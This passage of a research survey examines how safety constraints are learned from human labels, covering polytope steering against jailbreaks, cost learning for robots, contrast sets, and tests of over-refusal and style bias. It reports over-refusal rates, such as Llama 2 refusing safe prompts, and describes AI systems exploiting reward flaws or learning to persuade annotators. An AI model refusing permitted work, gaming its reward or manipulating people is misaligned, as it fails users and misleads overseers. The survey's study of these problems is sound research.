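Together, the limits enclose a region called a polytope, with one flat side, or facet, for each limit. A text counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit.

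With the named features from the painkiller example, two facets would be enough. The limit −M ≤ −0.5 requires the daily maximum, and D ≤ 0.5 forbids the adult dose. A facet can also include an exception. If C is 1 for a verified clinician and 0 for anyone else, D − C ≤ 0.5 forbids the adult dose to everyone except clinicians. But SaP's features are unnamed, and each facet can put weight on any of the 16,384.

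The main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa + \phi_k\!\cdot\! f - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa - \phi_z\!\cdot\! f + \xi_z\big]_+$$

where κ is a safety margin and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A safe text adds to the loss unless it satisfies every limit by at least κ. An unsafe text has to break only one limit, z, by that margin.

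The label "unsafe" doesn't identify which limit a text broke, so z has to be chosen. This is the second step of the inference described in the first section, deciding which difference caused the label. SaP first assigns each unsafe text to the facet it violates most, then randomly moves some texts to other facets they also violate until the texts are spread widely enough across the facets. This keeps a few facets from accounting for all the unsafe texts, but a random assignment isn't evidence of why a person labelled a text unsafe.

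### Steering back inside

SaP checks the language model's activations while the model generates text. If they fall outside the polytope, SaP searches for the closest activations inside it, and the model continues from the result. The search takes 100 small steps on an approximate version of the problem, so it may end with activations that are still outside the polytope.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 with nine kinds of attack, including adversarial prompts generated by search, jailbreaks written by people and plain harmful requests. They used the strongest attack, an adaptive one, only for testing, and trained each model's polytope on responses to the three of the other eight that worked best against that model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after steering, and the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge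 in 57 subjects.

| Model | Eight attacks, average | Adaptive attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0% → 0.05% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2% → 1.7% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

Steering stopped nearly all of the first eight attacks but none of the adaptive ones. The paper combines all nine attacks into one average, which for Qwen2 falls from 27.57 to 11.81 per cent and could be misread as moderate protection against every attack.

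Some of Ministral's improvement may not be real safety. Chen and colleagues report that, under many attacks, steering can make this model's output incoherent, which counts as a failed attack. Similarly, some of the preference pairs discussed earlier labeled nonsense as the less harmful response. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation scored by a language model, steering raised the average score for Llama2 and Ministral but lowered it for Qwen2, from 6.03 to 5.49. The researchers attribute such changes to fluctuations in the judge's scores.

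The MMLU scores also don't show how often the boundary is wrong. One comparison kept the polytope but replaced any token it classed as unsafe with "Sorry". Ministral's MMLU score then fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, so the polytope must have classed many harmless exam answers as unsafe. Steering presumably moved the activations in those cases too, but not far enough to change the answer. Neither MMLU nor MT-Bench is designed to test harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, where a misplaced boundary would matter most.

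A boundary's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to how well it worked for steering. An ordinary neural network of about the same size classified Llama2's activations with 97.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.2 per cent for SaP's polytope. But steering with that network gave the nine attacks an average success rate of about 5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for SaP. The gap was much larger on Ministral, at about 41 per cent compared with 3 per cent. Also on Ministral, the concept encoder reduced the average success rate of seven of the attacks from 51.5 to 1.7 per cent.

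### What the facets detect

Chen and colleagues tested whether individual facets correspond to particular harms. They trained polytopes with 50 facets on BeaverTails, whose texts have labels for 14 categories of harm, but used only the safe and unsafe labels in training. They then measured how much information each facet's violations gave about each category.

Without the concept encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight categories. With the encoder, strong associations were more often limited to a single category. This shows some specialisation, but the scale may exaggerate it. For each category, the researchers divided every facet's figure by the highest one, so the top facet always scores 1, even if its association with the category is weak.

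They also masked words in texts about child abuse to see which facets reacted. One facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and more weakly to words about abuse, and a third to bullying and more weakly to violence. In texts about terrorism, some facets reacted to one concept and others to several. These results reasonably describe what a facet reacts to, but they don't establish where it separates acceptable from unacceptable text. A facet that reacts to "kidnapping" might also reject advice on preventing kidnapping.

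The data also may not contain many separate constraints. On BeaverTails as a whole, a polytope with a single facet classified 81.2 per cent of texts correctly using Llama2's activations, compared with 82.2 per cent for the version with more facets. Many facets were hardly ever violated during training. Extra facets helped more with defence, where Llama2 needed about 20 to stop nearly every attack, but a facet that improves steering isn't necessarily a separate rule the annotators had in mind.

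### Learning costs from comparisons

SaP learns from labels on single texts. In preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), Li and colleagues learn a cost function from both comparisons and labels. They assume that an annotator judges which of two robot runs is safer and labels each run safe or unsafe.

Li and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model with costs in place of scores, so the annotator is more likely to prefer the run with the lower learned total cost, C. They treat each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run at the limit, whose learned cost they set at 0. The chance that a run is safe is then σ(−C). Like the separate safety labels discussed earlier, these labels supply the threshold that preferences alone lack.

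A cost function can fit all of these labels and still give the wrong average. Suppose a robot makes ten runs, and the limit on their average true cost is 20. Nine runs have a true cost of 10, and the tenth, in which one collision led to many more, has a true cost of 200. The average is 29, so the robot's behaviour breaks the constraint. If the learned cost is −0.5 for each of the nine safe runs and 4 for the tenth, every run is in the right order and on the right side of zero, but the average is −0.05, so the constraint appears to be satisfied.

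The labels do little to correct this, because a learned cost of 4 already gives the tenth run a 98 per cent chance of being unsafe, and raising it further hardly improves the fit. Li and colleagues argue that costs in safe reinforcement learning are often heavy-tailed, with a few very large values, because one accident tends to lead to others. A standard Bradley-Terry fit produces a more symmetrical distribution and so underestimates the average cost.

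Their remedy is a dead zone, which requires an unsafe run to have a cost well above zero. The loss for an unsafe run changes from −log σ(C) to

$$-\log \sigma(C - \delta)$$

With δ = 1, a cost of 5 gives the same loss that a cost of 4 gave before. If the tenth run's cost rises to 5, the average becomes +0.05, and the learned constraint correctly shows a violation.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail. But their proof shows only that the dead zone raises the cost of every unsafe run. It treats a run slightly over the limit the same as a disastrous one, so it can correct the average without recovering how severe each violation was.

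### How PbCRL performed

The main tests used simulated robots. In the three hardest tasks, a robot had to reach a target, push a box or press the right button while avoiding obstacles. The table shows the true average cost, with the reward in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Ordinary Bradley-Terry costs | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) |
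| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

PbCRL kept the average within the limit on all three, though it lost a lot of reward on the pushing task. On Goal, the robot trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry costs looked nearly safe because its average learned cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the limit of 0, but its true cost was 35 per cent too high. RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes/no cost for each step, made the opposite mistake, keeping the true cost on Goal down to 8.2 but earning a reward of only 5.8.

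Classification accuracy again did not reveal the problem. On Button, the ordinary cost model labelled 82 per cent of runs correctly and PbCRL's labelled 80 per cent, but only the robot trained with the ordinary model broke the limit.

The ordinary method did succeed on Walker2d, one of three easier tasks about walking speed, where it stayed just under the limit of 5 and earned more reward than PbCRL. This fits the explanation, since going slightly too fast is less likely to lead to a series of further violations than hitting an obstacle is.

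The size of the dead zone, δ, strongly affects the true cost. On Goal, the true cost was 27.5 with a δ of 0.1, 18.5 with a δ of 1, and 16.5 with a δ of 2, which also lowered the reward. Identifying 1 as the best value required knowing the true costs, which a developer working from human labels would not know. PbCRL partly addresses this by adjusting δ during training so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe in a small batch of new runs. Without this later stage, the cost on Goal was 22.7, which is again over the limit.

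A second added term trains the cost model to give different runs clearly different costs, because nearly equal costs provide little guidance for training. It barely changed the final cost on Goal but raised the reward from 20.7 to 23.4. With ten times as much weight on this term, the reward fell to 6.5.

A program generated all the labels for the robot runs from the true costs, without errors, and the 18,000 queries in the first stage used runs from a robot that had already trained on those costs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume noise-free feedback. They did use human labels in a small test with the language model Llama-3.2-1B. With another language model as the judge, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF, an earlier method with separate reward and cost models. The two methods were about level on helpfulness. It is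 also less clear why single text responses would have heavy-tailed costs, because a harmful answer doesn't set off a series of collisions as a robot's mistake can.

### Safety labels without a cost function

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) argues that errors in separately learned rewards and costs accumulate over long tasks. Its method, PreSa, trains the policy directly from two kinds of label. Annotators choose which of two segments of behaviour did the task better, ignoring safety, and separately mark each segment safe or unsafe, so they don't have to judge which of two segments was more unsafe.

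As in direct preference optimisation, a segment's score, ψ, measures how much more likely the policy in training is to produce it than a reference policy. PreSa minimises the usual preference loss, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(y\,(\psi - z)\big)\Big] \ge q$$

where y is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, z is the average score, and q is a strictness level such as 0.95. The policy meets this condition by making safe segments more likely than average and unsafe ones less likely. A Lagrange multiplier again adjusts the balance.

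This condition is weaker than it first appears. Gong and colleagues first require every segment to reach q, but in training they require it only on average. The condition also applies to the segments in the dataset, whereas the limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to the policy's own behavior. They prove that satisfying the condition on a large dataset carries over to new segments from the same source. This doesn't guarantee safety after deployment, because a new policy can reach situations that the dataset doesn't cover.

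In simulated tests with 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, PreSa was usually safer than the alternatives trained on the same feedback, though it often earned less reward. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. On a group of tasks with simulated balls and drones, PreSa averaged a cost of 0.29 and a reward of 0.28, compared with 1.71 and 0.53 for a version of Safe RLHF. But PreSa exceeded the cost limit on 3 of the 17 tasks the paper reports individually.

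The strictness level, q, worked as intended. On a drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. But at 0.85 the cost was still 1.13, so a developer can't tell from q alone whether a policy is safe. On one task, a middle value of another setting gave a cost of 2.8, while the values on either side gave about 0.1, although Gong and colleagues describe PreSa as robust to its settings other than q.

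They also collected human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, and this experiment is the most relevant to preference data. A policy trained on overall preferences, in which people weighed safety and performance together, drove safely 80 per cent of the time at an intersection and 73 per cent of the time in a U-turn. PreSa, which used separate labels for safety and performance, drove safely 87 and 83 per cent of the time. The difference supports asking about safety separately, but these percentages seem to come from 30 drives per task, so the difference is two or three drives in each.

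### A proposal for constraints in natural language

Chua and colleagues propose learning constraints in natural language from good and bad demonstrations. Their proof-of-concept experiment uses a much simpler setting, in which an agent moves through a grid of 25 rooms by reading descriptions such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and choosing a direction. One room is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous partway through training.

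The learned constraint is a table with 100 entries, one for each combination of room and direction, that records the estimated chance of a violation. The experiment never turns this table into a sentence. Training subtracts half of the estimated chance from the reward at each step instead of imposing a strict limit, so a large enough reward could outweigh a violation.

The method also crudely treats every step of a route that enters a dangerous room as a violation, including steps taken well before the danger. This may be why the finished table gives some harmless moves slightly raised probabilities.

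With this table, the agent entered dangerous rooms 0.83 times per attempt, compared with 1.76 without a constraint, but reached the goal safely in only about a fifth of attempts. With DistilBERT, a small language model, violations fell to zero, but the agent still succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts. With a handwritten constraint, the same model succeeded 90 per cent of the time, with 0.08 violations per attempt. Zero violations is weak evidence that DistilBERT had learned which rooms were dangerous, because an agent that never left the first room would also have none.

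### Boundaries that nobody can read

Chen and colleagues call their polytope an explicit model of safety. It is explicit in that it is separate from the reward and has a definite threshold. A developer can measure how far a text exceeds each facet, tighten one facet without changing the others, and count violations. But a polytope with 50 facets has over 800,000 weights, plus about 67 million in the encoder for the larger models. Nobody could tell from reading these weights that the annotators' rule about painkillers was missing. A developer could spot a missing rule among the readable rules of the last section, even where the judge doesn't enforce them strictly.

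PbCRL's cost function is also separate and measurable but not readable. PreSa is less explicit than either, because its constraint exists only during training, after which only the policy remains. The grid world's table can be read as a map of dangerous rooms only because the researchers named the rooms in advance.

None of these methods depends on close pairs:

| Method | What the labels record | How examples are matched |
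|---|---|---|
| SaP | whether each text is safe | not matched |
| PbCRL | which of two runs is safer, and whether each is safe | random runs |
| PreSa | which of two segments did the task better, and whether each is safe | random pairs |
| Grid world | whether each route avoids danger | two unmatched sets |

PbCRL and PreSa compare two examples at a time, but those examples may differ in almost every way. Large labelled sets are easier to collect than near misses and are enough to place a boundary that mostly separates safe from unsafe examples, but they are less useful for finding out why the boundary belongs there. If nearly all the unsafe texts in a set are also rude, a facet that detects rudeness will fit the labels well.

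Close pairs could help with this. As an earlier section explained, when a rule has a flat boundary, the difference between an example and its closest contrast is proportional to the feature weights. The difference between a safe text and its nearest unsafe counterpart would therefore give the direction of the facet between them, and SaP would not have to assign the unsafe text to a facet partly at random. However, the two texts must be nearest in the model's activations, not just in wording. An annotator who deletes one sentence about the daily maximum changes the text only slightly, but the activations may move a long way, and across several facets at once.

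## Testing whether the learned constraint is the intended one

Written principles, reward models and learned boundaries can all be checked on new cases in the same way. Developers usually hold back some preference pairs and count how many of their labels the rule reproduces. This is a weak test because the held-back pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Two rules that agree on everything in that source get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

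### What held-out pairs leave undecided

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls the missing cases systematic gaps. In both the training and test sets of one large natural language inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in sentences that follow from the caption but often appear in sentences that contradict it. A model that has learned to associate these words with contradiction can therefore score well on both sets.

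Held-out data with a few exceptions can still mislead a developer who looks only at the overall score. Leave the adult dose aside, and suppose that 990 of 1,000 held-out painkiller responses either are short and state the daily maximum or are long and omit it. The other ten break the pattern, and annotators mislabel 5 per cent of all responses. The rule "must state the daily maximum" then matches about 95.0 per cent of the labels, and "must not be long" matches about 94.1 per cent, a gap that a developer could easily dismiss as noise. The two rules disagree only on the ten exceptions, so all the evidence for choosing between them is in those responses, where the correct rule should match nine or ten of the labels.

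### Cases on which the rules disagree

A stronger test is to deliberately find or write such cases and ask a person whether each response is acceptable, rather than which of two responses is better.

Suppose now that the data contain no exceptions. Annotators accepted every short response that states the maximum and rejected every long one that omits it. Four rules fit these labels, and they differ only on the two kinds of response that the data lack:

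| Rule | Long, states the maximum | Short, omits the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Must state the maximum | accept | reject |
| Must not be long | reject | accept |
| Must state the maximum and must not be long | reject | reject |
| Must either state the maximum or be short | accept | accept |

In the first round, the developer takes the acceptable 24-word response from the opening example and adds 80 words about measuring and storing the medicine. Annotators accept the longer response, which eliminates the second and third rules. In the second round, the developer shows them the response "How much does she weigh? The packet lists a dose for each weight." They reject it, which leaves only the first rule.

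A developer who stopped after the first round might still have a rule that allows any short reply. A learner limited to conjunctions would have stopped there because it cannot express the fourth rule.

The extra 80 words could have side effects, like any other edit, so it is safer to write two long versions with different additions.

When many rules still fit the examples, the most useful new case is one that about half of them accept, because either answer then eliminates about half. A developer could apply the same approach to the two rival constitutions that reproduced PRISM's labels equally well, by running both on a large pool of unlabelled pairs and paying people to judge only the pairs that the two label differently. For a rare prohibition, the pool may contain no such pair, and somebody will have to write one.

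### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues turned close pairs into a general method for testing language models. They took examples from the test sets of ten datasets and had experts make small changes that usually reversed the correct answer. One original sentence correctly describes a picture of two similar dogs facing each other. The edited versions change "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, which makes them false. A model that relies on some feature the edits preserve will give the same answer for the original and the edited versions.

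These edits resemble those other researchers use for training, but Gardner and colleagues kept theirs for testing because training on similar sets could teach a model new shortcuts. They also avoided checking each edit against an existing model, so that the test would not focus on that model's weaknesses. For many of the datasets, roughly 1,000 edited examples took about a week of one person's work.

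Models did up to 25 per cent worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests. The drop was especially large under a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every example in it right. Low consistency can come from ordinary mistakes as well as from a wrong rule. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all of a set of four right only 66 per cent of the time.

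Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows the model's rule is wrong near that example, but a pass does not show the rule is right, because nobody can label every similar case. The three painkiller responses in the opening table form a small contrast set, and a model that had learned "exactly one figure in milligrams" would get all three right.

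### Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the same design to test whether assistants refuse too much. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, a prompt about killing "a Python process" (stopping a program) became one about killing "a person". The unsafe prompts are necessary because an assistant that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

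The researchers read every response themselves. The table shows how often each model refused a safe prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
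| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral 7B without a system prompt also complied with even the most unsafe requests, while GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. All these models date from 2023, so the figures don't show how often current assistants refuse.

The ten types of prompt will stay useful for longer, because each can expose a different wrong rule, and the overall refusal rate does not distinguish between these rules. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which a setting such as a video game made violent words harmless. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to certain words or phrases regardless of what the user means. GPT-4's refusals were mostly of a different kind. It fully refused 52 per cent of requests for private details about fictional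 characters, which suggests that it applied a reasonable privacy rule too widely.

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals from 38 to 14 per cent without changing the model's weights, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show what a model learned from its preference data. Those data can encourage a model to refuse too much or too little, since some safety pairs reinforce refusal as a shortcut while LMArena's labels, as discussed earlier, penalise it.

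### Separating substance from style

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models judge the content of a response or its appearance. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the design in detail. Each of about 1,330 prompts comes with three chosen and three rejected responses. The differences in content are subtle, and each group of three contains a concise version, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets. The reward model compares every chosen response with every rejected one, which makes nine comparisons:

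| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 per cent on the easy comparisons, 50 on the normal ones and 0 on the hard ones. Its average would be 50 per cent, the same as if it guessed every time.

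A good average score can also hide a reward model's reliance on style. One model might score 75 per cent on all three kinds of comparison, while another scores 100, 75 and 50. Their averages are equal, but only the second model's accuracy changes with the formatting.

*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong response. Of the 2026 methods described earlier, CDRRM does well on the benchmark overall, but the smaller of *DynaCF*'s two reward models still gets only half of the hard items right.

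The benchmark covers only the styles its developers chose, so a reward model could do well on it and still penalise apologies. It is also built on the assumption that style shouldn't decide the verdict, which would be wrong in the earlier example of a telephone service whose annotators rejected any answer over 100 words.

### Whether examples can identify a concept

These tests can eliminate particular wrong rules, but they don't settle whether any finite set of examples can identify the concept a person had in mind. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. *Extensions and Intensions* gives the example of someone who points at a tiger and says "tiger". The listener may take the word to mean "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing". Pointing at a harmless yellow object and saying "not a tiger" would rule out the second meaning, but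 other meanings would still fit.

In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (2018), Charlie Steiner considers an AI system that first learns a detailed model of the world without labels. People then show it a few examples of good behaviour, and it looks for what they have in common. Steiner expects it to learn the wrong thing, because many hypotheses fit the examples about equally well and some rely on incidental features, just as an image classifier may treat background grass as part of being a dog. More knowledge of the world would help, but he doubts it would solve the problem in principle.

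Steiner's more troubling objection is that one wrong hypothesis fits the examples better than the intended one. The examples are in the training set because people picked them, so a capable system could learn "what people would pick" instead of "what is good". The two differ whenever something can persuade or trick people into picking a bad example. He compares this to looking at a pointing finger instead of what it points at.

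Annotators' mistakes limit even the stronger test. Suppose a response confidently states a maximum daily dose that is far too high, and annotators accept it without checking. The response violates the rule "must state the correct maximum" but satisfies "must state a maximum that annotators believe", and the same annotators' judgments will always support the second rule. A pharmacist who checked the figure could tell the two rules apart, but the same problem would return for any error the pharmacist missed.

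Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why he gave up on his own proposal to train a system to find the boundary a person would consider obvious. An ancient Roman could learn which animals we call horses from a few gestures, because he already has the concept. Teaching him to recognise potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, would take far more explanation, even though it is physically simpler than a horse. A system whose concepts resembled ours would likewise need only short explanations for the things people care about. But even when the intended concept is easy to point to, the system will learn "what people would pick" instead if that fits the examples better.

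Steiner then considered treating each example as a deliberate message. If someone shows real strawberries and never plastic ones, the choice suggests that plastic ones don't count, even if they would fool the person. Preference annotators are seldom trying to teach this way, and Milli and Dragan's experiment showed the risk of assuming that they are. He also found that the system must first know which part of the world is the person sending the message, and specifying that is itself a problem of reference.

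There may also be no single intended concept. Steiner compares this to the word "heap", which people apply differently in different contexts without a definition. Annotators who forbid the adult dose for children may never have thought about a sixteen-year-old who weighs as much as an adult. If so, a test can't reveal their rule for that case, because they haven't made one yet.

### Extending a concept to new situations

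Stuart Armstrong has worked on what a system should do in such a case. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the features behind a goal stop fitting the world, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the goal across that change.

Armstrong's example is a set of photographs in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A system trained on this set could be responding to the faces or to the words. Later it receives photographs of smiling faces marked "sad". Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer match and to produce both candidate rules, instead of silently continuing with one. Somebody can then choose between the rules, much as annotators did in the two rounds on painkillers.

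Even a simple image has hundreds of features, so the developer needs a way to find the candidates. If each training image shows either two zeros or two 1s, one above the other, a classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled data to find which features vary separately in practice. If many new images have a zero above a 1, the developer needs to ask whether the top or the bottom digit matters. Similarly, unlabelled painkiller responses would show that length and the daily maximum vary separately, before anyone paid for a label.

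Some candidate constraints can't be distinguished using the available data. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, gives the example of a value that reverses once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, but that fits everything seen so far. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless something in people's behaviour hinted at them. That seems sensible, but he concedes that deciding which changes are relevant takes human judgement, which is part of what the system was supposed to learn.

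*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* distinguishes a concept from a test that only picks out its members in one environment. If all the dogs someone has seen are small and black, and nothing else in their environment is, then "small and black" identifies dogs perfectly. In a wider world, that test would include small black rocks and exclude white poodles. The order of new experiences also matters, because a person who meets wolves early may stretch "dog" to include them and then extend that broader category instead of the original one.

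*Communicating concepts in value learning* proposes, as a precaution, keeping the original examples and reinterpreting them as the system's understanding improves. A commenter objects that examples can't cover everything a very capable system might make. Such a system could study millions of good and bad burritos, then make one containing a tiny self-replicating machine. This burrito would resemble the good ones more than the bad ones, because none of the bad ones contained a machine either. The reply is that the system should also observe what happens to people who eat burritos, since scans of burritos alone may not teach it what is safe.

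In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong argues that AI systems still extend values poorly to new situations and that most alignment failures are examples of this. He points out that language models exploit flaws in their reward signals, fall for inputs designed to fool them, and go wrong when a verbal description no longer fits the situation. He also argues that a system pursuing a goal will search for unusual ways to achieve it, and that the stated goal and the intended one are most likely to differ in these unusual cases. If so, testing a learned constraint only on typical cases leaves out the most important ones.

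The essay gives arguments and examples but doesn't measure how often current systems extend a value wrongly. It also defines poor generalisation so broadly that almost any failure could count. Armstrong also has an interest in the conclusion, since the sequel, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, sets out a research programme that would need investment or grants.

### Concepts that models already have

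The main reply to these worries is that a pretrained language model has already learned concepts from predicting a vast amount of human text. *Alignment By Default* argues that any model good enough at predicting the world must represent human values, because people are part of the world. The main problem is then to find that representation. If a model already has the concept of a dangerous dose, a few examples might be enough to pick it out.

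Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAI model's text embeddings on a benchmark that asks which of two situations is more pleasant. Using only the direction along which the embeddings varied most, they got the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time without fine-tuning. BERT-large scored 74.6 per cent after training on the benchmark's full dataset.

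Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open models with internal coherence maximisation. Without using human labels, this method searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the generated labels matched human labels at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on the generated labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the models.

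Results on a second benchmark varied more. For Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense morality but only from 49 to 60 per cent on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Both benchmarks had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Still, the results make it hard to argue that such models lack moral concepts.

A model can have a concept without identifying it as the one a person means. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, includes a test designed to make it fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun. Llama 70B, told only to judge which poem was better, did no better than guessing. It presumably had the concept of the sun, but nothing indicated that the sun mattered. An unusual house rule about painkiller advice would be just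 as hard for a model to guess.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that naming a concept in the prompt may not be enough to elicit it. In one dataset, each political statement was true or false and also leaned left or right, with no correlation between the two. Most methods recovered political leaning whether the prompt asked for leaning or truth, because leaning was the more prominent feature in the model. In a set of online comments, methods similarly recovered toxicity instead of other features that the prompt asked about.

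Two of their other challenges are closer to learning a prohibition. In one, nearly all the training examples were safe computer commands, and the method had to recognise malicious ones. In the other, some questions had no objective answer, and the method was supposed to be less confident about them. No technique did reliably well on any of the challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

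These experiments mostly withheld labels for the task itself, so they don't refute the claim that a few well-chosen examples would be enough. For the political statements, the obvious choice would be one true and one false statement from each of the left and the right. Labels for those four would rule out political leaning as the intended concept, which no number of true statements from the left and false ones from the right would do.
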